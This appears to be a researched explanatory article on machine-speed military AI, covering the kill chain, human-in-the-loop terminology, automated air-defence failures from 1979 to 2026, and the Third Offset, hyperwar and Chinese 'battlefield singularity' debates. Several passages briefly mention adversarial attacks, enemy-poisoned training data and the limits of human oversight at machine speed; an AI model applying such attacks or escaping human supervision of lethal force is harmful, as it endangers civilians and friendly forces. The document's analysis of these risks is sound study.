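# Machine-speed warfare: military AI as an advantage and as a catastrophic vulnerability

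## What machine-speed warfare means and what is in dispute

Machine-speed warfare is fighting in which sensing, deciding and acting run too fast for a person to check each step. The idea predates today's artificial intelligence (AI). During the Cold War, navies and air-defence crews let computers aim and fire at incoming missiles because a human gunner could not react in time. Software now also picks out vehicles in satellite images, ranks targets and steers drones over the last stretch of their flight. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, summarise reports and draft plans, though they can also state falsehoods fluently.

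Many officers, officials and technologists believe that the force with the fastest software will win future wars, and some have predicted this since 2017 under the name "hyperwar". Others fear that unreliable systems working at that speed will kill the wrong people, fail when an enemy attacks them, or start a war that nobody chose. Outsiders find the argument hard to follow, partly because both sides use "speed" to mean several things. These meanings are easiest to distinguish by looking at a single attack.

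### One launcher, one hour

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) lists the six steps US forces use for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A hypothetical example of such a target is a mobile missile launcher that has parked beside a warehouse and will drive off in an hour.

Someone first has to find the launcher. Analysts who search drone and satellite images by eye may reach the right frame after the launcher has gone, while image-recognition software can scan every frame as it arrives and flag anything shaped like a launcher. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

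Fixing the target means establishing exactly where and what it is. Software can combine the picture with radar and intercepted radio signals, then produce coordinates and a score for how likely the object is to be a launcher rather than, say, a crane truck. Tracking keeps a sensor on the vehicle so that the bomb can be aimed at its current position. A program can hand over tracking from one drone to the next and find the vehicle again after it drives under a bridge.

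The step that soldiers call "target" is mostly staff work, and it can be slow. People confirm that the launcher is a lawful military objective, estimate the harm to anyone in the warehouse, choose a weapon, clear the airspace and put the case to an officer with the authority to approve it. AI can propose the weapon, run the damage estimate and draft the file. The engagement starts with the order to strike. An aircraft or missile then flies to the launcher, and software called terminal guidance may steer the weapon over the last stretch, even without a radio link. To assess the result, software can compare pictures from before and after the strike and recommend a second one.

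People could complete this whole chain within an hour before modern AI. Benitez recounts that at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the site. Finding the target and deciding to strike took about 48 of the 60 minutes, and this is the part of the chain where AI could save the most time. Despite its speed, the strike failed to kill Hussein, whom US troops captured alive that December. Errors early in the chain also carry through to the later steps. If a crane truck is mistaken for a launcher, good tracking and quick approval only mean that the truck is bombed sooner.

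### Why speed came to look decisive

Much of the faith in speed goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who described fighting as a loop: observe, orient, decide, act. To orient is to make sense of what one has observed. Each side's actions change what the other side observes, so whoever completes the loop first leaves the opponent acting on outdated information. Suppose the launcher's crew always moves after forty minutes. Attackers who need fifty minutes to strike will hit an empty lot every time. If they cut that to twenty, they can hit the launcher with the same bomb.

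Boyd's own work supports raw speed less than the slogan suggests. He was talking of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, but never wrote down what the loop was, and in 1989 he still described a plain sequence of four steps. The sketch he finally drew in June 1995 instead puts orientation at the centre. *The OODA Loop and Lean* explains that culture, past experience and new information feed into orientation, which can guide action directly. On this version, a force that misreads the situation gains nothing by acting on the misreading sooner.

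Virginia Bacay Watson, of a US military research and teaching centre in Hawaii, argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that advantage is moving from explosive power to the speed and coherence of decisions. When an attack takes minutes instead of hours, the other side has less chance to hide, move or adapt. Human analysts also tire and have to divide their attention, whereas a software network that follows ships across an ocean day and night keeps the ships exposed even if nobody fires.

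### Who decides, and with how much time

Military AI comes in two forms that public debate often confuses. A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets and plans, while a person formally decides. For example, it might rank forty possible launchers for an officer to consider. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, as when a drone circles over a valley and dives on whatever its camera matches to a launcher.

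A second vocabulary describes the person's place. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches it to US weapon categories. With a human in the loop, a person must choose or approve each target. A human on the loop can watch and call a halt, but the weapon proceeds unless someone does. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after switching the weapon on. (This loop is the weapon's own cycle of selecting and attacking, and has only a loose connection with Boyd's.)

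The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. If an officer picks a particular launcher or formation of tanks, a missile that then homes in by itself counts as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. If the officer orders attacks on any launcher of a certain model, the weapon selects the specific target and counts as autonomous.

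The line is less clear in practice. The directive counts weapons with a human on the loop as a kind of autonomous weapon, but many writers treat them as a separate category, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories. Software is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a program that picks targets and assigns drones to them without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. On that view, removing a single approval step can turn a targeting system from decision support into an autonomous weapon.

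US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. Commentators in War on the Rocks would drop the "loop" terminology because it implies constant supervision, which even conventional weapons lack, such as an artillery shell in flight.

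Being in the loop may give a person little control. In the launcher example, suppose the alert reaches the approving officer six minutes before the crew will leave. Her screen shows a photograph, coordinates, a score of 94 per cent and an estimate of civilian harm. Another drone pass would show whether the vehicle is a crane truck, but it would take ten minutes. She can approve the strike or let a possible launcher escape. If she approves, the file will record a human decision, although she had time to decide only whether to trust the software. Programs earlier in the chain also determined what she saw. Watson stresses that algorithms increasingly control which signals and options reach a commander at all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the pressure.

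A high volume of targets also reduces the time available to judge each one, unless the number of people making those judgments grows with it. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours in 2026. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have studied some sites long before the war.

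### Four claims that evidence can test

The quarrel over machine speed bundles together four separate claims.

One claim is that AI speeds up the steps of war. Anyone can test this by timing the same task with and without the software. The timing has to cover the whole chain, because finding targets faster may only lengthen the queue of targets awaiting an officer's approval.

The victory claim is that the added speed wins battles or wars. Supporting it requires evidence of outcomes such as ground held, losses suffered or a war that ended on better terms, not just a count of targets hit. The effect of speed is difficult to isolate because the force with the best software usually also has more aircraft, satellites and money.

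The reliability claim is that the systems work well enough in combat. Brittleness threatens this claim because accuracy can drop sharply when conditions differ from those in training or tests. Adversarial attacks also threaten it, because an enemy can deliberately alter a system's inputs or training data to make it err. What counts as "well enough" is a choice. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure alongside faulty code, and its stated aim is an acceptable level of unintended attacks. A system could reach the lowest possible level by never firing. A fair test must also account for how often people make the same mistakes without AI.

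The containment claim is that systems will fail, but people can keep the damage small. The evidence for or against it is whether someone catches an error, whether the error repeats in every unit with the same software, and how the enemy responds. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, gives two examples from cyberspace. Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, had spread to computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. The Russian NotPetya worm of 2017 had no such safeguards, and it spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and cost the world $10 billion. In a crisis between armed states, the worry is escalation, a rise in the violence or stakes of a conflict. The extreme case is a flash war, in which automated systems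 react to one another and escalate before anyone intends it.

A person can accept the claim about speed and reject all the others. Even if AI cuts the time needed to attack the launcher from fifty minutes to ten, the strike may not change the course of the war, because the enemy could have two hundred more launchers. The vehicle may turn out to be a crane truck. Or it may belong to a nuclear-armed state whose leaders interpret its loss as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

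### Who holds which view

The Pentagon's current leaders assert the speed and victory claims outright. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also been called since September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend.) Much of the speed he has in mind, though, is speed of adoption. He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Only some of the memo concerns tempo in battle, such as a project to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth again combined speed of adoption with tempo in battle in September 2026, when he announced a new Autonomous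 Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he took a lesson from Ukraine that a force needs a system built to adapt rather than one winning type of drone.

Supporters of this position and its doubters disagree over testing. Hegseth now treats barriers in "test and evaluation" as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Anyone unsure of the reliability claim needs those tests to judge it.

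Bondar and Mande at CSIS are as confident about victory as anyone in the Pentagon, and expect that the first country to build software that can direct masses of drones will have an advantage comparable to that of the first nuclear power. They want evaluation built in, but argue that waiting also carries risks because Russia is learning from every autonomous system it fields in Ukraine. Retired commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose mostly welcomed faster analysis but stopped short of letting AI make the decision. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

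At CNAS, Scharre urges the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and blames the delay on slow purchasing and resistant military cultures, not ethical rules. But he doubts that people can supervise everything AI does at machine speed, and lists ways it can go wrong, including invented facts and training data poisoned by an enemy. Watson accepts that tempo brings advantage but worries chiefly about containment, because the systems that make a force more precise in battle also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

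The firmest opponents reject some of these weapons on principle as well as on the evidence. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons because of operational risk, unclear accountability and the legal duty to tell fighters from civilians. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned against weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would allow such weapons but write the requirement for human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can spare civilians because it can hit military objectives more accurately than people do without it.

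## Automated air defence and missile warning, 1979 to 2003

Militaries first adopted machine-speed systems in missile defence, where the attacker determines how quickly the defender must respond. These automated systems were usually fast enough, and their worst failures mostly came from misidentifying objects. In one case, the crew misidentified an object even though its computers had the correct data.

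### Seconds to react

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. If the missile is flying 5 metres above the sea and the radar is 20 metres up, that happens at about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 90 seconds later. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second takes about 33 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice the new object, decide that it is a missile, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps while other missiles approach from other directions.

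The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began installing in 1980, is a ship's last layer of defence. It has a six-barrelled cannon and its own radars. Its computer searches for objects closing on the ship, calculates from their speed and course whether they could hit it, then aims and fires. The radar tracks both the shells and the target so the computer can correct the aim. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second but has a range of only about 1.5 kilometres, which the slower missile in the example covers in five seconds. Nobody could approve each burst in that time, so the crew decides beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic.

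Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, works at much longer range. It links a powerful radar to computers and interceptor missiles, tracks many objects at once and shares the data with other ships. Normally people identify each object and decide whether to shoot. Paul Scharre of CNAS told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a warship's crew can also activate an automatic mode, in which the system detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. He said militaries have had such modes for decades but have not used them widely in combat.

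The US Army fielded its ground-based counterpart, Patriot, in 1984. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In both, the radar detects an object and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, so the operator is "on the loop". An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

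Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first missiles fired in a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly jets and airliners. Hawley and colleagues judged the software too "brittle" to handle aircraft on its own, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it to engage Iraqi Scuds, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one.

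### False alarms of nuclear attack

Warning of a nuclear attack allows more time. A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, although a missile launched from a submarine could have arrived sooner. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, collected signals from satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and from radars that track missiles. Its computers passed the results to other command posts but could not launch anything.

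On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of alarm, before they found that there was no attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, attributes the alarm to simulated data that had accidentally entered the live system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, calls this a distortion because the false attack came from simulation software. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* also includes a secret letter in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, advised him that false warnings were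 virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would contain them.

Another alarm tested those safeguards at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any launch. The officers still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's command post received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

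Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the crew was still following the conference's procedure.

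Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. Investigators traced the fault to one chip in a device that assembled messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error.

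In their Senate report, Hart and Goldwater deny that the country came close to nuclear war, because people had to approve every step and had judged the data correctly. But the GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It said the chip cost 46 cents, while fixing the chip, the test procedures and the facilities cost over $16 million. Hart and Goldwater worried about whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if false data had arrived just before it.

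The best-known Soviet case rests largely on the later account of the officer involved. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported one US missile launch and then four more. He had minutes to respond. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov distrusted the new system and thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Petrov called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Later accounts attribute the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

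Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned its own sensors or understood the stakes, and researchers have since explored this doubt with language models in simulated crises. But Petrov was less certain than the outcome suggests, and later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He and the American officers could also check a second kind of sensor, and no attack was under way to damage it.

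### Why a good detector can mostly be wrong

An alarm for a very rare event is usually false, even if the detector is good. For example, a warning system might make 10 million checks, with a real attack under way during one in every 100,000. It might catch 99 per cent of the attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other checks.

- The 10 million checks include 100 real attacks, and the system catches 99 of them.
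- The other 9,999,900 checks produce about 10,000 false alarms.
- Of roughly 10,099 alarms, 99 are real, which is just under 1 per cent.

An officer who trusted this system's alarms because it is "99 per cent accurate" would be wrong about 99 times out of 100. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one check in ten is a real attack, as it might be for a ship during a missile salvo, the same detector is right in about 99 per cent of its alarms. Automatic fire can therefore be sensible during a salvo even when it would be reckless on a quiet day.

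Adding a second detector of a different kind greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the first system, makes its mistakes independently, and both systems must detect an attack before anyone acts. The 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 10, and the pair would still detect 98 of the 100 attacks, one fewer than the first system alone. About 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. NORAD used this principle by pairing heat-sensing satellites with radars. But the chip that failed in 1980 handled data the computers had already processed, so it could produce a warning of an attack that neither kind of sensor had reported. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

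Hart and Goldwater count 78 NORAD conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, none of which involved an actual attack. Operators who see that record have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too. That expectation helps prevent a mistaken war but could slow the response to a real attack.

### Iran Air Flight 655

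On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and Iranian fighters. The Vincennes shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

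The ship's recorded data did not match its crew's reports. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* describes tapes showing a steady climb and a constant civilian identification code. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew concluded the plane was diving at the speed of a fighter.

| | What the ship's data showed | What crew members reported |
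|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when Rogers ordered fire | Descending |
| Speed | Slow, rising gradually | As fast as a fighter |
| Identification code | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The codes come from a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio on the aircraft answers an electronic query. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from the distance of the airfield. That setting did not follow the airliner as it moved, so the false code may have come from a military aircraft elsewhere. The operator announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer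 suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the identification.

Crowe found the reports of a descent the most puzzling error. Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, and then a crew member began to call out that it was descending. Three others agreed, though perhaps not independently. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first such report, Rogers decided to fire.

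Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, that its sensor data were accurate, and that its makers had never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. He held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. He thought correct reports would probably not have changed the outcome, because the plane was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. There is some reason to doubt this. According to the Iran Chamber Society, the crew of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, although the Sides was not in the gunfight.

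The crew made these errors because they believed one another's spoken reports over the computer's correct data. This was not automation bias, the excessive trust in computers that critics see in AI-assisted target lists. But the displays made the reports harder to check. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays in a crisis.

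### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The two cases involved different machine errors. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working. British investigators thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly if it had known more about the wider operation.

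After that loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it detected the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

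Crews had little time to question a track. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) give the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes. According to the slides, crews might leave the system on automatic despite its faults because a missed missile could kill thousands of people, especially with a chemical warhead, whereas a mistaken shot at an aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

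The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed three shortcomings. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and headquarters. Their operating procedure was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

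The scarcity of real targets explains much of the Patriot's high error rate. Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500 flights, and many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot. But there were so few real targets that these mistakes made up two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

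An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the interceptor that hit the F/A-18. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, but after the Gulf War the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the operators' skill at keeping track of friendly and enemy aircraft. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require of the person at the console. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect even trained crews to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because people are bad at staying alert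 for hours in case they have to intervene.

Tighter control also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Interceptions, and friendly fire since 2024

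The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success in Patriot's nine engagements with the missiles it was sent to Iraq to stop. Those missiles caused no deaths or damage among coalition forces. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot had failed against low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles.

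Patriot had also failed by not firing in 1991, when a Scud hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Congressional auditors, whose findings The Register (2004) reprinted, blamed a software fault that made the tracking calculation inaccurate. An operator waiting to approve the launch could not have helped, because the system had failed to track the missile.

Naval defences have had a much longer test since late 2023, when US warships in the Red Sea began shooting down missiles and drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A Navy officer told The War Zone, in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat. The Houthis did not hit any of them. This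 is strong evidence that fast, heavily automated defence works for a ship facing a salvo.

Another identification failure occurred in the same campaign on 22 December 2024, when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning American jets for Houthi cruise missiles. One interceptor destroyed an F/A-18 after its two crew members had ejected. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire. The ship's data link had been failing for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know that the IFF was down. Investigators held the captain responsible for wrongly deciding to shoot, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The officer who spoke to The War Zone said the IFF problem extended beyond one ship, and the Navy has spent more than $55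 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. Two decades earlier, the Defense Science Board had said it was puzzled that nobody ever properly fixed IFF.

Investigators have not publicly tied any friendly-fire loss in the 2026 Gulf fighting to automation. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the loss of three F-15E jets in the war's first days to Kuwaiti air defences, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. The list of losses in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still gives no cause beyond friendly fire.

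On 4 December another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot ejected safely. In its preliminary assessment, the command blames "incorrect targeting" in a "highly dynamic operating environment" and leaves open whether a person or a machine misidentified the jet (quoted in Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation continues. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has adopted "Incorrect Targeting" as its official replacement for "friendly fire".

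## The prediction that war would outrun human decisions, 2014 to 2022

Phalanx and Patriot had the narrow job of stopping a missile seconds before it hit. In 2014 senior American officials began to predict that the same shortage of time would spread to the rest of war, and Chinese officers who studied their plans were soon making bolder predictions. Because little of the software had been used in combat, believers and critics argued until 2022 mostly from theory, fiction and analogies with chess, Go and the stock market.

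### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the Pentagon began a search for what it came to call the Third Offset. An offset makes up for an enemy's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces. The main advocate was Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who described two earlier offsets in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). In the 1950s the United States prepared to use small nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army. Once the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, that threat was no longer believable, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to guided bombs and missiles that rarely missed. By 2015 Russia and China were spending heavily to match these weapons.

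Work had some evidence that war was already getting faster. Ukrainian commanders fighting in the east of their country had told the Pentagon that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio. Work wanted machine-learning software to sift intelligence and handle tasks too fast for people, and planning aids to help commanders decide. He also wanted soldiers to wear electronic aids, crewed aircraft and ships to work alongside uncrewed ones, and weapons to keep working when an enemy jammed or hacked them.

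A network would connect all of this. Work gave the example of seven missiles fired at a group of enemy ships. One flies high and records how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something that isn't in its library, it reports back, software suggests a response, and the commander adjusts the next seven missiles. The gain comes more from learning between salvos than from reacting quickly. Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the goal was to achieve battlefield effects faster, and that faster decisions alone were not enough.

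He insisted that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he accepted machines that defend against attacks at machine speed. Israel's Iron Dome already calculated which incoming rockets would land on empty ground and did not intercept them. For everything else he preferred people and machines to work together. His favourite example was the two amateurs who used three personal computers to beat both chess grandmasters and chess programs in 2005. The example is less convincing now, because the best chess programs gain little from a human partner.

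Two of Work's other remarks mattered more to the later dispute. He admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could perfect and protect such a network, though he thought good design and defences that learn could make it possible. He also offered a "hypothesis" that authoritarian governments would drift towards total automation because they distrust their own people. Soviet planners had intended to automate their own strike network in this way. If he was right, those governments would not match American restraint.

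### Hyperwar

Work kept people at the centre of his plan, but John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, expected machines to take over most decisions. In *On Hyperwar*, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in 2017, they defined hyperwar as conflict with almost no human decisions left in Boyd's loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would form a plan, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of decisions along the way.

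They also see advantages beyond faster reactions. A headquarters can make only so many decisions before its staff need sleep, but an army can run as many copies of a program as it has computers. Linked programs could also gather hundreds of weapons at one point and scatter them before the enemy responded, so that a small force could repeatedly beat parts of a larger one. Skills would spread by copying software, so a drone could load a program expert at destroying air defences for one mission and one expert at dogfighting for the next. A crash would destroy only the hardware.

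Allen and Husain illustrate this with two fictional attacks on American destroyers. In the first, set in January 2018, an unnoticed cyberattack blinds the ship's sensors and locks its defences. A swarm of drones then cripples the ship within minutes, and the captain orders the crew to abandon it. In the second, set in May 2027, defensive software defeats the intrusion in microseconds, warns the fleet and sounds the alarm. The captain launches his own swarm with a hand gesture. The ship takes three hits and loses sailors but survives, and the captain reflects that human decisions had nearly lost it at almost every point.

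The decisive difference between the two ships is that the second one's cyber defence works perfectly. Allen and Husain therefore assume the reliability that their critics dispute. They also do not consider that the same update that makes every drone an expert can give every drone the same flaw. The Red Sea campaign only partly supports their prediction, because the American crews fought with people in command, against an enemy that had nothing like the coordinated swarm in the story.

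### China's "battlefield singularity"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had been late to computerise and feared falling a generation behind again. For *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) read its journals, newspapers and patents to find out what it expected of AI. She found that officers expected a shift from "informatized" war, which depends on information technology, to "intelligentized" war, in which AI would matter as much as networks do now. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the PLA's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

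Much of the excitement came from a 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The PLA held high-level seminars about the match, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. Some strategists took AlphaGo's win as proof that a machine could analyse a war at least as well as a general. But Go is an unusually poor model of war in the respects that matter most to software, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

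A few Chinese writers took the idea further and predicted a battlefield "singularity", when human minds could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping only ultimate authority.

Kania's evidence does not show that the PLA had adopted this as policy. The PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy in 2017, and some of its writers reminded their colleagues that AI is not "all powerful". Its habits of command could encourage or discourage automation, since senior officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome software that lets them bypass those people but hate handing authority to a program. Kania thought full autonomy was unlikely any time soon, although she noted that PLA thinkers discussed taking humans out of the loop more openly than the US military did.

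She also found that PLA researchers had followed the Third Offset closely and borrowed much of its vocabulary, including the distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop". Work, for his part, had cited Chinese investment in robotics and a Russian general's talk of robot units as reasons to hurry, so each military was treating the other's predictions as evidence for its own.

### Chinese doubts, then and now

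*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Most of the hopes that Kania described still appeared in these articles, including the hope of overtaking the United States. But many of the writers also worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on its own side. CSET points out that American debate often overlooks these misgivings.

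Since then, China's military has publicly maintained that commanders decide. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's top military command. The number of articles asserting that human commanders have final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of this increase reflects growth in AI coverage overall, from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of AI articles making this assertion rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the military's public commitments, which may differ from what officers believe or what engineers build.

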